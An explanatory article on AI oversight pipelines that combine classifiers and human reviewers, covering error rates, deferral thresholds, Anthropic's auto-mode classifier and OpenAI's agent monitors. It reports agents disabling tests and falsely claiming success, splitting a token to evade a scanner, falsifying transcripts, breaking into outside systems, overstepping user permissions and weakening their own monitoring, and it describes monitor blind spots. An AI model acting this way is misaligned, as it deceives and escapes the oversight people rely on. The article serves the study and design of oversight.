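# Human roles in AI oversight pipelines that combine human and automated review

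## How an oversight pipeline works and what people do in it

An oversight pipeline is the sequence of automated and human steps an organisation uses to check what an AI system produces or does and act on the result. Organisations build them because AI systems now generate more text, code and actions than people can review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer OpenAI write that they automated code review because the volume of machine-written code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly.

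In a typical pipeline, classifiers cover most of the material and people read a small part of it. A classifier is any automated component that labels or scores a piece of AI work. Many classifiers are language models prompted with a description of what to look for, and researchers call such a model an LLM judge when it rates the work of another AI system. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's classifiers flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50.

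### One transcript from recording to decision

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or send messages. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent cannot find the fault, so it disables the test, merges the change into the company's main codebase and reports that all tests pass. This example is invented, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found agents that merged changes without authorisation, and agents that disabled tests after reasoning that they should not.

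In the first stage, software saves a transcript, a record of what the agent read, wrote and did in the session. Every later step depends on this record, which can be incomplete or false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during internal testing, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. Cost also limits what is recorded. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank could not practically store every model call, reasoning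 step and tool use of its agents, and would have to choose how much detail to keep.

The next step is automated screening. A classifier scores the transcript, and a score above the threshold produces a flag, which marks the case as one that may be harmful or out of bounds. In the example, the evidence is the conflict between the command that disabled the test and the agent's report of success. Developers often run a classifier that needs little compute on every transcript, then run a more compute-intensive one on those that look suspicious. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one screening system from 23% to about 1% in this way. However, a classifier can flag only the transcripts it is run on. OpenAI had classifiers that examined its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests from which the Hugging Face attack began.

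The pipeline then sorts flags by severity, since a stolen password calls for a different response than a disabled test. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules assign a response to each finding according to its scope and severity. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that, out of tens of millions of transcripts at OpenAI over about five months, some 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to people, and none reached the highest. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that a later filter may discard a transcript that an earlier classifier had rightly flagged, so that nobody reviews it.

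A reviewer then has to establish, for each surviving case, whether the engineer had allowed the agent to disable the test, whether the test was obsolete anyway, and whether the false report was a concealment or a mistake. Long sessions make this slow, and some tools exist only to direct the reviewer's attention. *Transect* (2026), for example, turns the transcript of a long test run into a report from which a reviewer can pick out the episodes worth reading. The report can show that the agent's activity shifted near a context compaction (when software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more), and the reviewer can trace both events back to the original text.

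Once analysis produces a finding, someone must decide whether to close the case, reverse the merge, withdraw the agent's permissions, stop the agent, or escalate to a more senior person. A review of the literature on accountability for language models by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, lists what this stage requires: an escalation path with a trigger, a named recipient and a response time, and someone with override authority, the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. A reviewer who has neither may correctly identify the disabled test but be unable to get it re-enabled.

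Finally, the result returns to the start of the pipeline, where it may change the rules or be used in training. OpenAI, for example, responded to the Hugging Face incident with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. A talk on OpenAI's automated code review, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes review results as an extra training signal for AI systems. A verdict on one disabled test can therefore affect how a classifier scores later cases, or how a future agent behaves when it cannot find a fault.

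### The people and what each can change

Six human roles recur across these stages. One person may hold several of them, and small organisations may leave some empty.

| Role | When the person acts | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule writer | Before any transcript exists, and again after a case has exposed a gap | The definition of harm, the severity levels and the thresholds |
| Labeller | While developers build, test or retrain a classifier | The example judgements on which the classifier is trained or measured |
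| Approver | During the session, before an action takes effect | Whether that action goes ahead |
| Analyst | After a flag | The account of what happened, and whether the case goes further |
| Adjudicator | When analysts disagree or a case is serious | The final verdict and the response to it |
| Auditor | Outside the flow of cases | No single verdict, but potentially the design of any stage |

A rule writer affects every later case, whereas an analyst directly affects only the case under review. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives example rules for an agent that handles patient intake at a clinic, with detectors for a confidence score below 0.8, any missing vital sign and an intake longer than 300 seconds. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.7 would change which cases that detector flags among all later patients. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a threshold as an accountability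 decision, for which the organisation should record its reasons.

Analysts need enough expertise to understand the work they review. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's analysts are AI control researchers, specialists in containing AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a bank employee reviewing a flagged customer application must tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in handling alerts.

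Auditors are most clearly useful for finding faults that produce no flags. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that the activity would be monitored at all. They also report that the system missed all calls from subagents (helper agents that another agent starts). An analyst could have judged every case in the queue correctly without discovering either fault.

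### Checking before an action and after it

A check before an action blocks it until a classifier or an approver allows it, while a check afterward reviews the record once the action or the whole session is over. In the example, an earlier check could have kept the change out of the main codebase. A later check would find the change already there, and someone would have to reverse it. Reversal is often good enough for a code change, but it doesn't help with a leaked password or a payment that the recipient has already spent.

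Checking in advance has its own drawbacks. The agent must wait, and when people do the checking, frequent requests can wear down their attention, a decline known as approval fatigue. The check also has less evidence to draw on, because the agent in the example has not yet written its false report at the time of the merge. And a refusal may not resolve the problem. Pistillo and colleagues observe that blocking classifiers generally stop individual actions, after which an agent can keep looking for a workaround at machine speed.

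A check after the action can use the whole transcript and need not slow the system down. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* places its evaluators outside the running system for this reason. The drawback is delay, which Pistillo and colleagues divide into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In a case they cite, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the classifier raised its flag within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay in this case came after the human review had begun, so a faster classifier would have saved very little time.

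Whether a check happens before or after an action takes effect depends partly on speed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its end, and that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before actions take effect. Chaturvedi and colleagues use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" for a slightly different distinction. A person in the loop reviews each output, while a person on the loop supervises the system's overall behaviour and may never look at a particular action.

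### Error measures and the base rate

Several quantities describe how well a classifier performs and how reliable its flags are. Suppose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all transcripts that are harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the classifier has a miss rate of 10%, meaning it fails to flag 10% of the harmful transcripts, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, meaning it flags 0.4% of the harmless ones.

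| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 4,090 | about 995,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 90 out of about 4,090, or 2.2%. A classifier that errs on only 0.4% of harmless transcripts still produces a queue in which 98% of the cases are harmless, because there are so many more harmless transcripts to err on. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

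precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The formula shows that reducing false alarms would help the reviewer more than reducing misses. A classifier that missed nothing would raise precision only to 2.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its present level, 0.04%, would raise it to about 18%. *Policy Cards* sets a precision target of 0.9 for its clinical agent, measured as the share of escalations that clinicians later judge warranted. The classifier in the example could reach that figure only by raising no more than 10 false alarms in the million, about one four-hundredth of the present number. This kind of target also does not measure the cases that never reached a clinician, so an organisation could meet it by escalating only the most obvious cases.

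The base rate matters just as much, and it depends on what the rule writer counts as harmful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. If 2% of the million transcripts were harmful, the same classifier would flag 18,000 harmful transcripts and about 3,900 harmless ones, for a precision of 82%. A classifier's precision in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another.

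At 2% precision, the reviewer mostly rules harm out. There are about 44 harmless cases for each real one, and at ten minutes a case the queue would take one person some 680 hours. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer's work, because a reviewer who closed every case unread would be right 98% of the time and catch nothing. Computer security analysts work in conditions close to those in the example. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and who routinely miss critical signals. Srikumar and Nguyen also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, though it is unclear how much of this is due to false alarms.

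The usual remedy is a second filter between the classifier and the reviewer. Suppose it removes 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases. The reviewer now receives 81 harmful transcripts and about 200 harmless ones, a far more manageable queue with a precision of 29%. If the reviewer recognises four in five of the harmful ones, the pipeline catches about 65 of the original 100, a miss rate of 35% compared with 10% for the classifier alone. Organisations seldom know all of these rates. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages of its pipeline, and that it occasionally changes filters without measuring how many real cases the change loses.

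Anyone who builds or evaluates such a pipeline has four questions to answer. Which decisions go to the classifier, and which go to a person? What do people do between the flag and the decision? Would the same actions have followed without them? And what changes when the classifier is trained on human judgements, given that reviewers mostly see cases that an earlier classifier chose?

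## Deciding which judgements people make and which the classifier makes

An organisation that cannot have people review every case must choose which ones they review. Six properties of a case affect that choice: its severity, whether the damage is reversible, how many similar cases arrive, how long the decision can wait, whether evidence can settle it, and whether it depends on someone's values or consent. These properties often favour different choices, so any division of the work between people and the classifier is a compromise. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described in some detail how they divide it. Anthropic's classifier checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect, while OpenAI's monitor at first checked sessions after they had ended.

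### Six criteria

Severe cases are the obvious candidates for human judgement, because losing a database is much worse than spending ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and a person with authority can answer for the decision. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic lists incidents from its internal log in which agents deleted shared branches of a code repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter a live database. The company advises against replacing careful human review with its classifier where high-stakes infrastructure is involved. But a case must be identified as severe before it can be sent to a person for that reason, and in a large pipeline a classifier does the identifying. Sending cases to people by severity therefore works best when the danger is easy to see, as when a command names the live database.

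If a mistake is easy to undo, a person can review it later, or only when something goes wrong. In auto mode, Anthropic's agent may edit files inside the user's project without any check, because version control (software that stores earlier versions of files) lets the user inspect and reverse the edits. This approach depends on somebody inspecting them. An engineer could restore the disabled test from the earlier example in a minute, but only after learning that the agent had disabled it.

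Volume usually determines which judgements people make and which the classifier makes. Around 200 people working full time for five months could have read only ten million of the transcripts that OpenAI's monitor covered in that period, at one minute each. High volume also causes approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, though most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove inattention.

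The classifier is better suited to urgent decisions, because an agent can issue its next command within seconds, and a person who must approve each one either stalls the work or arrives too late. Severe actions are the ones that most need a person's judgement, but some of the worst also take effect fastest. One solution is to let the classifier take a protective step that is easy to undo, such as pausing the session, and leave a person to decide whether to lift the pause. A mistaken pause only delays the work, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms than if the classifier ended the session for good.

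Software can answer some questions without a language model or a person. For example, a fixed rule can check whether a command writes outside the project directory. It is much harder to establish whether an agent's false report was a lie or an error, since the evidence may be scattered over hours of activity. A person with time and expertise has an advantage here, but the sign-off of a reviewer who has neither adds little accuracy.

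Finally, some questions, such as whether a user consents to an action, have no answer until a person gives one. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. A classifier can predict what the user would have said, and may usually be right, but the user has not agreed to the deletion and bears the loss when the prediction is wrong. An organisation can settle many questions of value in advance, as when a rule writer forbids agents to post company code on outside sites. Consent is harder to get in advance because users rarely foresee what an agent will try to do.

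### A check before the action: Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users who tired of this could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure, or turn off permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic described a third option, auto mode, in which a classifier answers most of the requests in the user's place.

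Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that fixed rules allow, such as reading files, searching text and anything the user has explicitly permitted. Anthropic suspends the broadest of these permissions when auto mode starts, such as permission to run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. The second tier contains edits inside the project directory, which also skip the classifier. The classifier checks everything else, including running other shell commands, making web requests, changing files elsewhere on the machine and starting subagents.

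The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the fast filter and skip the second stage.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. Users can change these rules, add exceptions and list the outside services they trust. Anthropic also instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

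The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of commands, including the text of files and web pages, because outsiders can plant instructions there to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate classifier scans those results and adds a warning for the agent when they look suspicious.

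Withholding this material removes context that the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a listing or invented it. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the command results worsened performance on its test set. It also tested giving the classifier only the commands, without the user's messages, which produced the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

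After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in only after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total. If no user is present at that point, it terminates the process.

The full classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a very long session could reach the 20-block limit by accident, after about 5,000 harmless calls on average. If errors were independent, the chance of mistakenly blocking any given three harmless calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. They are not independent, because an agent that retries a blocked action often submits something similar. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something the user would not want, or that the classifier keeps wrongly blocking a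 legitimate task. A person can help in either case. However, both limits count every block equally, no matter how harmful the blocked action would have been. If an agent tries to delete a live database, is blocked and moves on to other work, Claude Code does not stop to ask the user about it.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The set most informative about what the classifier misses contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to complete its task by going beyond what the user would have approved.

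| Measure and test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check re-examines only what the fast filter has blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch overeager actions the filter missed. It can also mistakenly clear actions that the filter was right to block. Whether the reduction in false alarms is worth this risk depends on how common and how serious overeager actions are. If 10 out of 10,000 calls were overeager, a figure invented for illustration, the slower check would prevent about 810 mistaken blocks and let through about one more overeager action. This is an excellent trade if that action creates an unwanted file on a test machine, but probably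 a bad one if it erases a customer's records.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. The full classifier missed 17% of them, which corresponds to nine actions. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates compatible with a sample, runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% miss rate does not correspond to a whole number of actions, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%, and Anthropic does not explain the figure. If the filter missed three or four, the full classifier missed five or six more.

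The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may also make the classifier look better than it is. The actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and a classifier may well do worse on those. The results also don't show how well a person would have judged the same actions. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission requests, and arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. There was no direct comparison with human approvers until August 2026.

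In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the user's messages for consent. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a codebase). The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything and a force-push overwrites the code's existing history. In another example, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action.

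Consent is harder to classify than danger because the scope of a permission depends on what the user had in mind and how well they understood the consequences, much of which is not in the text. A dangerous command has recognisable features that rules can list, such as a deletion or the address of a live system. The restricted input may make consent even harder to judge, because the classifier receives a user's "yes, go ahead" without the agent's question. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking the user whenever the danger is clear and the permission doubtful would bring back some of the interruptions that Anthropic built auto mode to remove.

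### A check after the action: OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and assigned a severity level to anything suspicious. It received almost everything that auto mode's classifier does not, including the results of the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Anthropic points out that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless, but it may miss an agent whose reasoning hides its purpose, which a check on actions can catch.

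Human reviewers saw only the conversations that the classifier rated as severe enough. There were about 1,000 of these over five months, or about seven a day, few enough to read with care. The classifier judged the rest alone, so reviewers could not correct a serious case that it had rated as minor.

The 30-minute delay matters a great deal if the purpose is to stop agents from misbehaving, but little if it is to learn how they misbehave. The delay also begins only when the interaction ends, so if an agent leaked a password in the first minute of a four-hour session, the monitor might not examine the leak until about four and a half hours later.

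OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and others besides. This is encouraging, but it does not establish the monitor's miss rate, because employees report only the harmful cases they notice, which are likely to be the conspicuous ones that a classifier also finds easily. Suppose that 40 of 100 harmful sessions were conspicuous and 60 were subtle. If employees reported 20 of the conspicuous sessions, and the monitor caught all 40 but none of the subtle ones, it would have flagged every session that employees reported and still missed 60% of the harmful ones. Even if the reports were a random sample of harmful sessions, a monitor that flagged all 30 of 30 reported sessions could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

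The monitor's coverage was also incomplete. In March OpenAI put it at 99.9% of internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports a later outside estimate for agents running inside the company on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, which put the share of their traffic that monitoring could cover at only about 75% to 94%. The two figures describe different traffic, so they do not contradict each other. But measuring the monitor's accuracy on the sessions it checked would miss any harm in the rest.

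### What OpenAI changed in July and August 2026

The first change followed a problem with checking actions one at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, the agent split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in one place. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

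OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it unfolds. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The pause is the reversible protective step described above. The user now makes a decision that the March design had left to the company's reviewers, if anyone. The user knows best what they allowed, but they may know much less about the risk to systems that other people run, and they also want the task finished.

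To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more than before, but published no rates. It judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity, though another reviewer might have rated one of them higher. In that case, an agent explored other running machines under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

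The July attack on Hugging Face revealed a different weakness. No monitor was running on the tests involved, but people at OpenAI had still received warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool also alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. More warnings would probably have achieved little unless someone was responsible for connecting them and acting on them.

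OpenAI's response in August therefore changed both the human and automated parts of the pipeline. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page security and research staff, who may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes pausing the default for unsure reviewers, who would otherwise tend to let the work continue. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also promises to specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it.

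OpenAI also uses auto-review, in which a second model examines commands that need special permissions before they run and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company requires auto-review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested from the Hugging Face incident.

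OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the claim is little evidence of how the monitors would perform on a new kind of attack. The page would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it, and earlier warnings had not led to action.

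By the end of October OpenAI had automated more of the investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes four layers. Lightweight classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they pass goes on for further review. A language model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events, and for sensitive work a further layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Internal Codex traffic skips the first layer. Software now does much of an analyst's work, and the responder receives an account of the case with the alert.

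False alarms still limit when alerts reach that responder. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that only alerts from training the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Other alerts page people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic, the kind of work that the March monitor covered. Help Net Security reports two cases in which internal agents disabled or weakened the monitoring itself. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately.

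### What each design leaves to people

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | OpenAI's monitor, March 2026 | OpenAI's severe alerts, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who becomes involved | The user who set the task | Company reviewers | Security and research staff |
| What triggers it | 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total | A severity rating of moderate or higher | A severe alert, where paging is on |
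| What the person decides | Whether and how the agent continues | What happened and what should follow | Whether to pause or end the activity |
| What happens before they decide | The agent waits, or the process ends if no user is present | The action has already taken effect | The activity usually continues, though some critical alerts pause it automatically |

In auto mode, the user decides what the agent may do at the start of a task and again when the agent gets stuck. This makes sense because only the user can give permission. But the classifier's most common serious error is to conclude that the user permitted an action when they did not. The user is not told when the classifier wrongly allows an overeager action, even though they are the person best able to correct this error.

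OpenAI's March design gave company reviewers a broader view, so they could compare sessions, recognise a pattern across several users and recommend changes to the agent or its environment. They could not prevent the actions they reviewed, and the transcript did not always contain the information they needed. To decide whether an agent had exceeded its permission, a reviewer might still have to ask the engineer who granted that permission.

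The last row of the table matters most when people are slow or unavailable. A Claude Code process with no user present ends once it reaches the limit on blocks. At OpenAI, the activity that triggered a severe alert in August would continue until a person stopped it. According to Diario TI, the company was still working in October on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If the person paged slept through the alert, this safeguard would delay the work rather than risk letting an attack continue until morning.

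## Setting the threshold for sending a case to a person

Each of these designs sends a case to a person when it reaches a cut-off, such as a severity rating or a number of blocks. Where a classifier scores each case, the cut-off is a threshold on that score. Raising the threshold leaves more harmful cases to the classifier, while lowering it makes reviewers spend more time on harmless ones. Decision theory offers a rule for choosing the threshold, but the rule requires estimates that many organisations do not have.

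### The deferral rule

An organisation should send a case to a person when the machine's expected error cost exceeds the person's expected error cost plus the cost of the review. An expected error cost is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has probability *p* of being harmful. A harmful action that goes ahead does damage *D*, and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs *W* in lost work. The reviewer has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, and each review costs *r*. The pipeline has three options, with these expected costs:

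- allow the action automatically: *pD*
- block the action automatically: (1 − *p*)*W*
- send the action to the reviewer: *pmD* + (1 − *p*)*fW* + *r*

Without a reviewer, the classifier should allow or block, whichever is cheaper. The action should therefore go to the reviewer when:

min[*pD*, (1 − *p*)*W*] > *pmD* + (1 − *p*)*fW* + *r*

In an invented example, a harmful action does $1,000 of damage and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $50. The reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. A review takes six minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $6.

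| Chance that the action is harmful | Allow | Block | Send to reviewer | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5.00 | $49.75 | $9.49 | Allow |
| 4% | $40.00 | $48.00 | $16.40 | Send to reviewer |
| 30% | $300.00 | $35.00 | $67.75 | Block |

With these costs, reviewers should see actions whose chance of being harmful is between about 1.1% and 17%. Actions above that range should be blocked without review, because a wrong block costs little here and the reviewer would let one harmful action in five go ahead. If a wrong block cost $500, perhaps because it halted a customer's system, the range would be about 3.8% to 69%. If the damage were $2,000 and everything else stayed the same, the lower limit would fall to about 0.5%. The result is quite sensitive to *D*, which is often the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

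*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a scheme in which developers add two thresholds to an existing classifier. The classifier decides alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

### Taking the reviewer's errors into account

Older methods use only the machine's confidence. In selective prediction, which some researchers call rejection learning, a classifier declines to judge cases in which its confidence is low. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea to work published in 1970. In a simple version, declining a case counts as a fixed fraction *c* of an error, so the classifier should judge a case only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*, or 90% when *c* is 0.1. In another version, the developer fixes the share of cases that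 the classifier may decline. Neither version accounts for how well the person who receives a declined case will judge it.

Learning to defer replaces selective prediction's fixed penalty for sending a case to a person with an estimate of the person's errors on each kind of case. Madras and colleagues describe a melanoma classifier that is unreliable on the non-pigmented form of the disease. Selective prediction would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the classifier should decide. In a software company, the same could be true of a database command that confuses both the classifier and a reviewer who has never managed a database. A person may also know something the classifier does not, such as what the user said in a meeting, and should then receive cases even when the classifier is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues proved that learning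 to defer reduces to selective prediction when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag show that, if all errors are equally harmful and the burden of review is ignored, the best policy is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. The comparison can also include the burden of review. For example, if the classifier is 80% likely to be right and the reviewer 90%, deferring prevents an average of one error in ten such cases, so it is worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than ten reviews.

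One training method treats "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. It rewards the model for giving the correct label, and also for deferring when the person judged that case correctly. A single model can then learn both which cases to judge and how to judge them. This helps most when the model is too simple to handle every kind of case, since it can concentrate on the cases that people get wrong.

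Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a classifier trained to specialize in the cases it keeps is weakest on those it would normally defer, which it must judge itself when reviewers are away. This problem is especially relevant to AI oversight because agents can work through the night and a faulty update can produce a sudden surge of flags. Training the classifier on every case makes it somewhat less accurate in normal conditions but more reliable when nobody is available.

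Most experimental support for learning to defer comes from simulated people. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts as well as real human labels for a set of small images. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extended the method to several reviewers with different biases and tested it on content moderation data, but these reviewers were also synthetic. These experiments show that a model can learn a pattern of human error that researchers built in. Real reviewers may err less predictably.

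### When the classifier's confidence is wrong

The deferral rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 1,000 actions a 3% chance of being harmful, about 30 will be harmful. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the models' known weaknesses.

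Suppose the classifier in the example assigns a 0.5% chance of harm to a group of actions, but 3% of them are harmful. The rule would allow them automatically, at an apparent cost of $5 each. The true expected cost is $30 each, compared with about $14 if they had been sent to a reviewer. Nobody sees these actions, so the error produces no warning. The opposite error, overestimating harm, is easier to notice because it fills the queue with harmless cases.

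A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about particular groups of actions. It might give every action a 1% chance of being harmful when the true figures are 5% for deletions and 0.5% for everything else. If deletions made up about one action in nine, the average would be right, but the rule would send no deletions to a person because 1% is just below the lower threshold.

Developers can correct many of these errors by having people judge a sample of cases at each score and replacing the score with the share they judged harmful. The sample must include cases below the threshold, which the normal queue doesn't contain. Developers should repeat this when they change the agent or the classifier, because the same score may then correspond to a different probability of harm.

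The estimate of the reviewer's accuracy can be wrong too. Alves and colleagues report that later researchers found Mozannar and Sontag's training method produces poorly calibrated estimates of whether the person will be right. If the estimate is too high, the pipeline will send reviewers cases that the classifier would have judged better.

### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

The rule so far counts only the reviewer's time against a review. When reviewers are already busy, each case they take also displaces another. The organisation should then rank cases by expected gain, the amount by which a review would lower the expected cost, and send the reviewers as many of the top cases as they can handle. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank cases by expected gain per minute of review.

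This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by suspicion alone. The table compares three invented cases that the classifier would otherwise allow. It assumes a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions and, for simplicity, never blocks a harmless one.

| Case | Chance of harm | Damage | Minutes to review | Damage averted per review | Damage averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a test configuration | 20% | $100 | 3 | $16 | $5.33 |
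| Overwriting a shared branch | 4% | $2,000 | 6 | $64 | $10.67 |
| Possible data leak in a long session | 2% | $10,000 | 60 | $160 | $2.67 |

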